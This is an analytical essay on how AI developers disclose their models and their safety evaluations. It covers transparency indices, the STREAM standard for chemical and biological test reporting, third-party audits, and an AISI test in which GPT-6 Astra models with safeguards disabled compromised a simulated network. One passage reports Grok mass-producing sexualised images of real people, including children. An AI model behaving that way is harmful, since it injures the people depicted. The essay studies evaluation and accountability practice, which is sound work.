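κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both scorers award a share q of the points, pₑ = q² + (1 − q)². The scorers worked before the companies replied, when the mean score was about 31 out of 100. Using that mean to estimate q gives 0.31, so pₑ = 0.57 and κ = 0.75. Using the final mean gives a q of about 0.41, so pₑ = 0.52 and κ = 0.78. Either kappa is conventionally considered substantial agreement. The two earlier editions had raw agreement of about 85%, or a kappa of roughly 0.7.

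The remaining disagreement, which averages almost 11 indicators per company, still matters for close rankings. If each of those indicators were equally likely to go either way, a company's score would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the gap between two companies would have a standard deviation of about 2.3. Google's two-point lead over Amazon and DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta therefore mean very little, but Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI is too large to be explained by this disagreement.

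Kappa doesn't measure how much both scorers missed, since they worked from the same report. The test of the AI agent gives some idea of how much they could have missed. For the six companies without a report of their own, the agent found more relevant information than the human searchers on an average of 13 indicators per company, and people found more on eight. People did better on upstream topics, where the answer tends to be deep inside a long technical document, while the agent did better on downstream topics, where the answers are scattered across many policy pages. The agent also brought back material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check everything. The team pooled both sets of findings before scoring, but since each search missed so much that the other found, both probably missed some of the same information.

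CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first by 23 points. The team discloses the partnerships and says they had no effect on the scores. Readers can check that claim against IBM's answers and the reasons given for each of its points.

### How much of the score is effort

The companies' replies to their draft scores raised the mean score by 9.71 points. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. Without those points, it would have scored 47, one point above Anthropic's final score.

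Writing the report helps even more. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Part of this gap must reflect attitude, since secretive companies are less likely to volunteer a report. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as downloadable weights or a change log, so the team could have found the evidence without a company's help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This difference is real but much smaller than the two-to-one gap in total scores. The rest of the total gap probably comes from the report itself, where a company can publish facts that were not public before. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

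These points reflect real gains in public knowledge. Once IBM publishes its mix of training languages in a report on Stanford's website, anyone can read it. But a score of 20 alone doesn't show whether a company is hiding things or whether nobody there had time to fill in a long questionnaire, as one company told the team.

### Whether transparency really fell

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Several other things changed over the same period, so the rise and fall may not mean that companies became more transparent and then less so.

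| Edition | Companies | Reports written by | Indicators | Mean | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Index team | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), index team (6) | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.69 | 95 |

The 2024 rise is easier to interpret because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators. The main change was that companies now wrote the reports. On average, they made new information public on 16.6 indicators, so much of the rise came from companies disclosing more when asked.

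The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because different companies took part. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had raised that year's overall average, while the four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and lowered it.

Even the drop of five or six points is an average of very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other four lost fewer than ten each.

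The questions had also changed, and some had become harder. Under the old rules a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other questions had become easier, so that a company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, and it gets credit on energy use if it explains that its cloud provider holds the figures. The net effect is hard to judge. The cleanest test would compare the same nine companies on the nine unchanged indicators, but Wan and colleagues give examples of changed answers instead of a total.

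Some of those examples do show companies withdrawing information:

- AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it gave no figure. It also stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta had listed the categories of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, in a technical report. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report either.
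- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and how the company warns, suspends and bans users. The card for o3 has much less on enforcement.

The 2024 version of the question on data size, which appears in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), already required suitable units and one significant figure, so a harder rubric can't explain the missing number from AI21 Labs.

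Other examples are weaker. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 chips, and in 2025 it disclosed 7.38 million chip-hours but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression, although chip-hours are arguably more useful for estimating how much computing went into a model. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship model was now closed, which is a change of business strategy more than a decision to hide something.

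The clearest sign of a decline may be the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report, which doesn't depend on the rubric. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed. In 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% did, and all seven companies that agreed had taken part before.

### The argument over what the index measures

Eight days after the first edition launched, Lambert (2023), writing with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers generally use "transparency" to mean releasing the data, the model and the evaluation procedures so that others can check and build on the work. They estimated that a project that did all of this but little else could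 score as low as 30. GPT-4 got half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model.

The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from a research collaboration that had made transparency one of its aims. The index team marked it down for not describing things that a research project doesn't have, such as an appeals process for banned users, and for not reporting who used it, which nobody can track once a model is free to download. The critics counted more than ten inapplicable questions, along with several errors where the information was in a linked paper. Their own rescoring gave BLOOM-Z 87%. The four critics were not neutral, since each had worked on the model or belonged to an institution that had, and they disclosed this.

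The critique also predicted that once transparency was scored, companies would work on raising their scores. The index team had pointed out that a company could reach 82 just by copying practices that at least one other company already followed. Lambert and his co-authors expected large companies to hire people to write documents that touch on every item but reveal little, while small developers fell behind.

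The index team has since accepted much of this criticism. It now leaves out academic and non-profit developers, so a project like BLOOM-Z would no longer get a score. That removes the unfairness, largely by conceding that the index is about companies, which is how Wan and colleagues now describe it. They also added questions about a developer's organisational chart, oversight and protection for whistleblowers, and they give a point for reproducible evaluations only if the developer releases its code and prompts. The critics had complained that the 2023 report didn't show how much companies' objections had changed the scores, and the 2025 paper gives that figure. Wan and colleagues thank Lambert in the acknowledgements for reviewing the new indicators.

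Other objections still apply. Releasing a model's weights, which lets outsiders test many of a developer's claims, earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use. The critics also wanted error bars to reflect disagreements between scorers, but the published scores have none.

The evidence for the prediction about gaming is mixed. Almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the team's sample answers, as one would expect from a company working through a checklist. But they also disclose IBM's training compute, the share of each language in its data and a breakdown of its costs, and most of its competitors publish none of these. The largest companies didn't get the highest scores either. Google, Amazon and Meta can afford the staff, but they scored between 31 and 41, well behind the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. Extra staff apparently can't make up for an unwillingness to disclose.

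The critics went too far in denying that writing about a model's possible harms makes a developer more transparent. They compared it to a gun company handing out leaflets about gun injuries, which is a fair comparison for a general essay on the dangers of AI. But when a developer lists the risks it considered while building a particular model, readers learn something about its process that they couldn't learn from the model itself, including which risks it didn't consider.

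### Why xAI scores 14 here and about 80% in the Atlas

The AI Transparency Atlas, the automated rubric for model documentation, gives xAI about 80%, among the highest scores, but xAI ties for last place in the index. Both relied on public information for xAI, since the company didn't write a report. Anthropic also scores higher in the Atlas, with about 80% against 46 in the index, but the gap for xAI is almost twice as large.

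The two teams looked at different sets of models, but this can explain only part of the difference in their scores. The index team gathered its evidence on Grok 3 in mid-2025. Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed later documents, including those for Grok 4.1, which they describe as concentrating heavily on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. Both teams scored Grok 3, however, and the Atlas gives it full marks for critical risk, whereas the index team gave it none of the five points on risks.

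The index and the Atlas also use different questions. xAI scored 14 points in the index: one for naming its computing provider, one on capabilities, four on the release, three on how the model should behave, three on its acceptable use policy and two on safeguards for people who build on the model. It scored nothing on training data, use of human labour, monitoring after release or the impact of its products. The Atlas has no questions on several of these subjects, and it gives safety far more weight than the index, which has only ten indicators on risks and the measures against them.

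Different weights alone would not bring xAI's score near 80%. Safety evaluation, critical risk and training data make up 60 of the Atlas's 100 points, and the index team gave xAI nothing for risks or training data. Applying the Atlas's weights to the index team's decisions would therefore give xAI roughly 40 points at most.

Most of the gap must come from what counts as an adequate answer. To earn the index's point on risk evaluation, a developer had to test its model before release and publish the results when the model came out. The index team accepted only official sources and gave no credit for vague answers. The Atlas's program might accept an outsider's blog post about Grok 3 and cyberattacks, but the index team would give it no credit.

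The index is the better guide to Grok 3 because people read the evidence, wrote down their reasons and gave the company a chance to dispute them. It is out of date for later models such as Grok 4.6, which is better documented.

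## Scoring whether reported evaluations can be checked

Of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, only IBM released the code and prompts for its risk tests, so a reader who doubts its figures can rerun the tests. For the other companies, readers mostly have to trust the reported risk results.

Evidence that lets outsiders check a published test result can be roughly ranked into levels, each ruling out another way the result could mislead.

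| Step | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer states a result | Silence, since later evidence can now contradict the developer | Whether the figure is correct and what it means |
| The developer describes the method | Misreadings, such as taking a multiple-choice score for an open-ended one | Mistakes in running the test, or a false description |
| Outsiders can reproduce the result | A miscalculated or invented figure | A test that measures the wrong thing |
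| An outside party has tested the model | A result that depends on the developer's own choice of tests | Bad findings that the tester was not free to publish |
| An auditor has seen the internal evidence | Bad results that the developer withheld or softened | Evidence hidden from the auditor, and changes since the audit |

The steps don't always come in this order. A government institute can test a model whose developer has described almost nothing, and the institute doesn't need permission if the model is downloadable. The higher steps also don't make the lower ones redundant, because even if an auditor has approved an evaluation, other researchers can't check it themselves if the method stays secret.

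Reproducing a result doesn't show whether the test's questions were in the training data. If they were, the model may have memorised the answers, and everyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. The direct check is to measure train-test overlap, which is how much of the test also appears in the training data. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the training data.

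### Many published results, few that outsiders can reproduce

Wan and colleagues counted how many of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published test results for their flagship models, and how many had released the code and prompts that would let someone else repeat the tests.

| Subject of the tests | Published results | Released code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 12 | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
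| The model's risks | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) | 1 (IBM) |
| How well the mitigations work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) | 0 |

No company disclosed its train-test overlap. IBM missed only five points in the index, including the one for disclosing this overlap. It lost another because outsiders could not reproduce its mitigation tests.

The drop from 12 companies to four has a plausible commercial explanation. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could expose a company to lawsuits. That doesn't explain why ten companies publish capability scores that nobody else can reproduce. Perhaps the prompts and software that produce a high score are valuable, and companies may also see little to gain from reproducibility when investors and journalists quote the scores anyway.

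Eight companies list the mitigations they add in the later stages of training, and five of them match the mitigations to particular risks. Readers can rarely learn whether these mitigations work.

The index gives no extra credit for describing how a test was done if the result can't be reproduced. A developer that explains its risk tests over ten pages but releases no code gets the same point as one that publishes only the scores. Releasing the code for tests of dangerous capabilities is often unwise, so the written description may be most of what the public can have.

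### STREAM, a standard for describing a test

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not red teaming or studies that measure how much a model helps human participants. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

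| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in question, the scores that would show the capability is present or absent, an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, how the graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, the prompts, tools and computing limits |
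| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, any disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. A developer that used human graders has to describe them, one that used a model as the grader has to describe the model, and a multiple-choice test needs neither description. About 20 therefore apply to a typical test.

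Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model, can change an evaluation's conclusion. In one of the standard's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five answers. In another example, human experts average 62%. A developer that published only the 47.3% figure could honestly report that its model was well below expert level.

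Each criterion is scored as one point, half a point or zero. A report gets half a point if it contains all the stated minimum information, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the items on a second list. The minimum for uncertainty, for example, is a measure such as a confidence interval, with its confidence level. A full point also requires the number of times the developer ran the test. A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty gets zero, because items on the second list don't count towards the half point.

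The number of runs matters because scores vary from run to run. The invented model's scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, the mean of ten runs has a standard error of 8.2/√10, or about 2.6 points, and a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. The interval for a single run would be about 16 points either way.

To meet the minimum for the criterion on example questions, a developer must provide one question with a sample answer. For full credit, it must also say whether the question is typical of the test in difficulty and in relevance to the threat. In their sample text, McCaslin and colleagues invent a question about enhancing a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the genetic changes, but a reader can still see that the model had to produce a detailed laboratory protocol, with safety measures and a way to verify success. They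 add a note that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 is an example of inadequate disclosure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes the report's account of a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". The report includes none of the questions, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or to plan. A high score might mean that the model knows textbook material or that it could guide an attack.

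McCaslin and colleagues score reports strictly. They count only what is in the model report itself, even if a missing detail appears in the published paper on the benchmark, so Google would get no credit for details that its cards leave to earlier cards. They also consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. This prevents a developer from making up for a missing margin of error with a good account of its graders. It also means that a report with one small omission fails along with one that contains almost nothing, and only the half points and full points distinguish them.

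The standard is weakest where a criterion applies only if the developer did something unusual. A developer that changes a published benchmark has to say so, but a scorer who doesn't know about the change can't mark the report down for leaving it out. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to see such failures.

A developer could also get full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test well enough for readers to see the flaws.

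### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published too little about their chemical and biological tests to be worth comparing. The team scored each test separately. The table shows the scores for two of OpenAI's tests and the highest score each for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

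| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best result, on biology research tasks | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best result, on two tests | 5 | 19 |

The reports scored lower than these counts suggest, because a partly met criterion earns only half a point. ProtocolQA earned somewhere between 5.5 and 11 of its 20 points, or 28% to 55%. Gemini's best tests earned between 13% and 26%.

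The developers left out different details. All three used versions of the same virology test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. A report that matched the best of the three on each criterion would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. Much of the improvement would have taken little effort, since some of the missing details, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

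None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues emphasize that the reports lacked example questions, full details on elicitation, and any statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

That last omission is probably the most serious, because without such a statement a developer can explain away almost any result. The sample text in STREAM lists five findings, such as beating the experts' average on at least two benchmarks, and commits the developer to a higher risk rating if three of them occur. In the example, the developer gives this list to the British and American AI institutes before running the tests. Anthropic had partly done this by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it had not said how the results would combine. Developers may reasonably prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, and Reed and colleagues ask only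 for an indicative list that the developer can later revise.

Missing context can change how a reader understands a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no better at it. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the version it used, and it could hardly have mentioned the difference, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. Still, it would have helped to say whether the easier version could distinguish between strong models.

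Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Their comparison has a flaw similar to the one they found in the o3 report, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, as they acknowledge in a note to their chart.

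All three authors helped write STREAM. Two of them scored most of the tests independently before the group settled disagreements, but only one initially scored the Gemini report. They sent their judgments to the companies before finalising them, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. The reports came out before the standard, so the low scores don't mean the developers tried to meet it and failed. The authors had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the much longer system cards of 2026 may well score higher.

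### What outside testers may see and publish

Even when a developer describes its tests well, readers learn about the model only through methods the developer chose. An outside tester can add an independent view, but how much it adds depends on what the tester is allowed to see, who pays for the work and who controls publication.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's position. The forum's members use outside assessors to confirm their own tests, examine a model by different methods, and supply expertise they lack. An expert who designs a biosecurity test for a developer's internal use supplies expertise but does not validate the developer's results. A system card that names an outside firm should therefore specify which of these jobs the firm did.

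An assessor might confirm a developer's work by rerunning the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this often exposes problems such as coding errors, biased scoring or a model that responds very differently to small changes in a prompt. An assessor can also review a test's design without running it, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Finally, an assessor can check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, looking for places where the developer used data selectively or treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

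The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to get much more, including the model's internals, records of training and governance, and interviews with staff. Companies are right to worry about leaks, but setting the minimum too low can make an assessment less informative. A tester who gets only the public version of a model may see it refuse dangerous questions without learning whether it could answer them. The forum accepts that a version with limited safety training may help, but stops short of recommending one.

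The two also differ on independence. The Frontier Model Forum lists independence of judgment among the features of a good assessment, but would let a company's own staff do some of the open-ended testing if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. Testing by the company's own staff isn't outside validation, though it may be good internal practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an audit firm. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

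Contracts are the hardest part for readers to judge. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated agreements, whose terms the public rarely sees. These agreements give developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum says little about contracts and lists protocols for sharing findings among the things the field still has to develop.

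The index's only point for openness on this is for naming the outside parties a company hires to evaluate risks. Five of the 13 companies earned it (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI). Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that didn't. Readers can't learn from a name how long the firm had for its evaluation or whether it could have published a bad result. A scoring scheme could easily add a question on whether the tester was free to publish without the developer's approval.

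### Grading how much assurance an audit gives

The phrase "independently audited" can describe very different audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work, which has nearly 50 authors.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper equates this level with current best practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, its near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company, including from models it uses only in-house. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had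 deceived them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so every audit available today leaves some room for deception.

The levels would make an auditor's statement much easier to interpret, provided that auditors apply them honestly. A company will want the highest level it can get, and an auditor that depends on the company's fees will want to grant it. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain business from the plan. Their claim that the industry needs auditors therefore deserves careful scrutiny, but they are also among the few people who know from experience what developers let outsiders see.

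Under the proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they stopped being true, since a change to the model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days. Most system cards have no such expiry condition, so someone reading one six months after release has to guess which results still apply.

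### A government test relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

An outside test can also be relevant to how a developer classifies its own model. OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity risk "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only "High".

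The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models, along with GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models compromised the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI interprets these results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and AISI cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the result therefore doesn't reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on.

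### When publishing the method would do harm

Developers have serious arguments against describing their tests in full. A detailed account of a bioweapons test could teach readers something about bioweapons, and a list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do the same. Publishing the questions can also ruin a test, because they may enter the training data of later models, which then score well using memorized answers.

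The argument applies to only a small part of what the developers left out. Nobody can build a weapon from the number of questions in a test, the margin of error, the experts' average score or the number of days the safety team had to consider the results. The argument is much stronger for sample questions and details of elicitation, and may partly explain why none of the three reports in the STREAM study fully provided either.

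Redaction mostly solves the security problem with publishing example questions. OpenAI published redacted questions from a biological test in 2024, and a reader can judge a question's difficulty without knowing which pathogen it concerns. Releasing one question from a private test also carries far less risk of contaminating training data than releasing all of them. Wan and colleagues found a similar compromise in how companies disclose their protections against theft of model weights. Eight of the 13 companies describe these protections, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

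Details of elicitation are harder to redact because the sensitive parts may be the evidence that the testers tried hard enough. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, for confidential review and print that body's statement in the model report. The developer then loses no points for leaving the details out. When Reed and colleagues scored the three reports, they likewise gave credit for details withheld on security grounds only if the report included such a statement. This rule is sensible because any developer could otherwise avoid an awkward question by citing security.

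Confidential review leaves the public dependent on the reviewer. An institute that has seen the prompts can confirm that the testers followed good practice, but an outside biologist still can't spot a mistake that the institute missed. The reviewer also needs to state what it saw and whether the developer could have stopped it from publishing criticism.

A similar exception would improve the index, because a responsible developer may be unable to release the code and prompts for its most important tests. The index would be fairer if it also gave the point for reproducible risk tests to a developer whose report names an independent body that reran the tests privately and got the same results.

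## Safety scorecards that grade disclosure and behaviour separately

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on how openly they share information and, under a separate heading, on the harm their products do. Comparing the two grades gives a rough idea of whether companies that disclose more also have better-behaved models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, published the index's fourth edition, Summer 2026, in July.

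### Six domains, seven reviewers

The Safety Index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Unlike the transparency index's yes-or-no questions, these indicators are headings under which the institute's staff collect facts about each company. Reviewers then grade each company on each domain as a whole.

| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, bug bounties |
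| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and treats risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and specifications, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, lobbying |

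The staff collected evidence from model cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results until 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, did the grading. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They used American letter grades, in which an A is worth 4 points, B 3, C 2, D 1 and F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

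Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 1. The letter grades are apparently rounded down, since a B- is worth 2.7 and Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the text above it.

Tests of models carry little weight in the overall score. Only four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are benchmarks, and Current Harms is one of six domains. If the reviewers weighted those nine indicators equally, benchmarks would make up 4/9 × 1/6, or about 7%, of the total. The overall grade therefore mostly reflects company policies and documents rather than how safely the models behave.

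### Recomputing the correlation

Behaviour enters mainly through Current Harms. The four benchmark indicators use results from outside the companies:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests on matters such as jailbreaks and social bias.
- AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that would violate regulations or company policies.
- TrustLLM covers six qualities, including truthfulness and privacy.
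- A set from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, includes tests of whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can manipulate an agent.

Disclosure has its own domain, Information Sharing. To compare the two, one can rank the nine companies on each and give tied companies the average of the places they share.

| Company | Current Harms | Rank | Information Sharing | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
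|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | B+ | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.5 | B- | 2.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.5 | B- | 2.5 | 0 |
| Z.ai | C- | 4.5 | D | 6 | 2.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | 4.5 | D | 6 | 2.25 |
| Meta | D- | 6.5 | D+ | 4 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 6.5 | D- | 8.5 | 4 |
| xAI | F | 8.5 | D | 6 | 6.25 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | D- | 8.5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With ties, the formula is:

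ρ = (A + B − Σd²) / (2√(AB))

Σd² is the sum of the last column, 21. A and B measure the spread of the ranks in each domain. With nine companies and no ties, A and B would each be (9³ − 9)/12 = 60. Each tied pair reduces that value by 0.5, and each three-way tie reduces it by 2. Current Harms has four tied pairs, so A = 58. Information Sharing has two tied pairs and a three-way tie, so B = 57. The correlation is (58 + 57 − 21)/(2√3306), or about 0.82.

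### Why 0.82 is weak evidence

Nine companies are too few for a correlation of 0.82 to establish much. Even if they were a random sample of AI developers, which they aren't, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.96.

The letter grades also don't show the companies' exact order. For example, Future of Life Institute staff put OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a C+. The correlation could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.93, depending on how the unpublished decimal scores break the ties in the two columns.

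Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the three leaders and everyone else. Among the other six companies, the correlation is only 0.32. Of these six, Meta discloses the most but has a middling Current Harms grade, while Z.ai and Alibaba disclose less and have the best grades. The overall agreement could therefore simply reflect the three leaders spending more on safety staff, who both write documents and make models safer.

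The grades also aren't independent, because both come from the same panel, even if not every member graded both domains. A reviewer who thinks well of Anthropic because of its long system cards may also grade its products leniently, and the reverse could happen with xAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for this.

One way around the panel is to replace the Current Harms grades with the benchmark results. Meta drops out because its model, Muse Spark, had no published scores on any of the four. For the remaining eight companies, the correlations with Information Sharing are:

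| Measure of behaviour | Rank correlation with Information Sharing |
|---|---|
| Current Harms grade | 0.89 |
| CAIS benchmarks | 0.78 |
| HELM Safety | 0.68 |
| TrustLLM | 0.64 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.38 |

Scores on all four benchmarks correlate with disclosure less strongly than the panel's own grade does. The correlations are still positive, so companies that disclose more tend to have models that do better on these tests. But with eight companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the correlations for the CAIS benchmarks do.

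These figures are also sensitive to single entries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on HELM Safety's bias test, which counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so the model may have answered in the wrong format. Its published HELM average of 0.87 covers only the other four tests. Including the zero would lower it to 0.70, move Google from joint fourth to seventh, and reduce the HELM correlation from 0.68 to 0.46. On AIR-Bench, Gemini's overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four of its category scores (0.81 to 0.85), which can't be right for an average. Using the mean of the categories instead would raise the AIR-Bench correlation from 0.38 to 0.53.

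Mismatches at individual companies are more informative than the averages. Alibaba has the highest HELM Safety score (0.98) and Z.ai has the highest AIR-Bench score (0.94), but both got a D for Information Sharing. A customer who relied on disclosure grades to shortlist models that refuse harmful requests would have excluded the top scorer on each test.

xAI is a different kind of mismatch. Its Grok 4.3 has the same HELM Safety average as Gemini and a better CAIS result, but the company got an F for Current Harms. The reviewers were reacting to Grok's mass production of sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that it made about three million such images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.

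Text benchmarks missed a serious public failure, which is a good reason to include incidents in a grade for behaviour. But incidents are hard to compare between companies, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will produce more lawsuits and press coverage than an equally flawed one that few people use. Some incidents also have little to do with the model. Meta's D- rests entirely on evidence other than benchmarks, including a $375 million penalty that a New Mexico jury imposed for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms.

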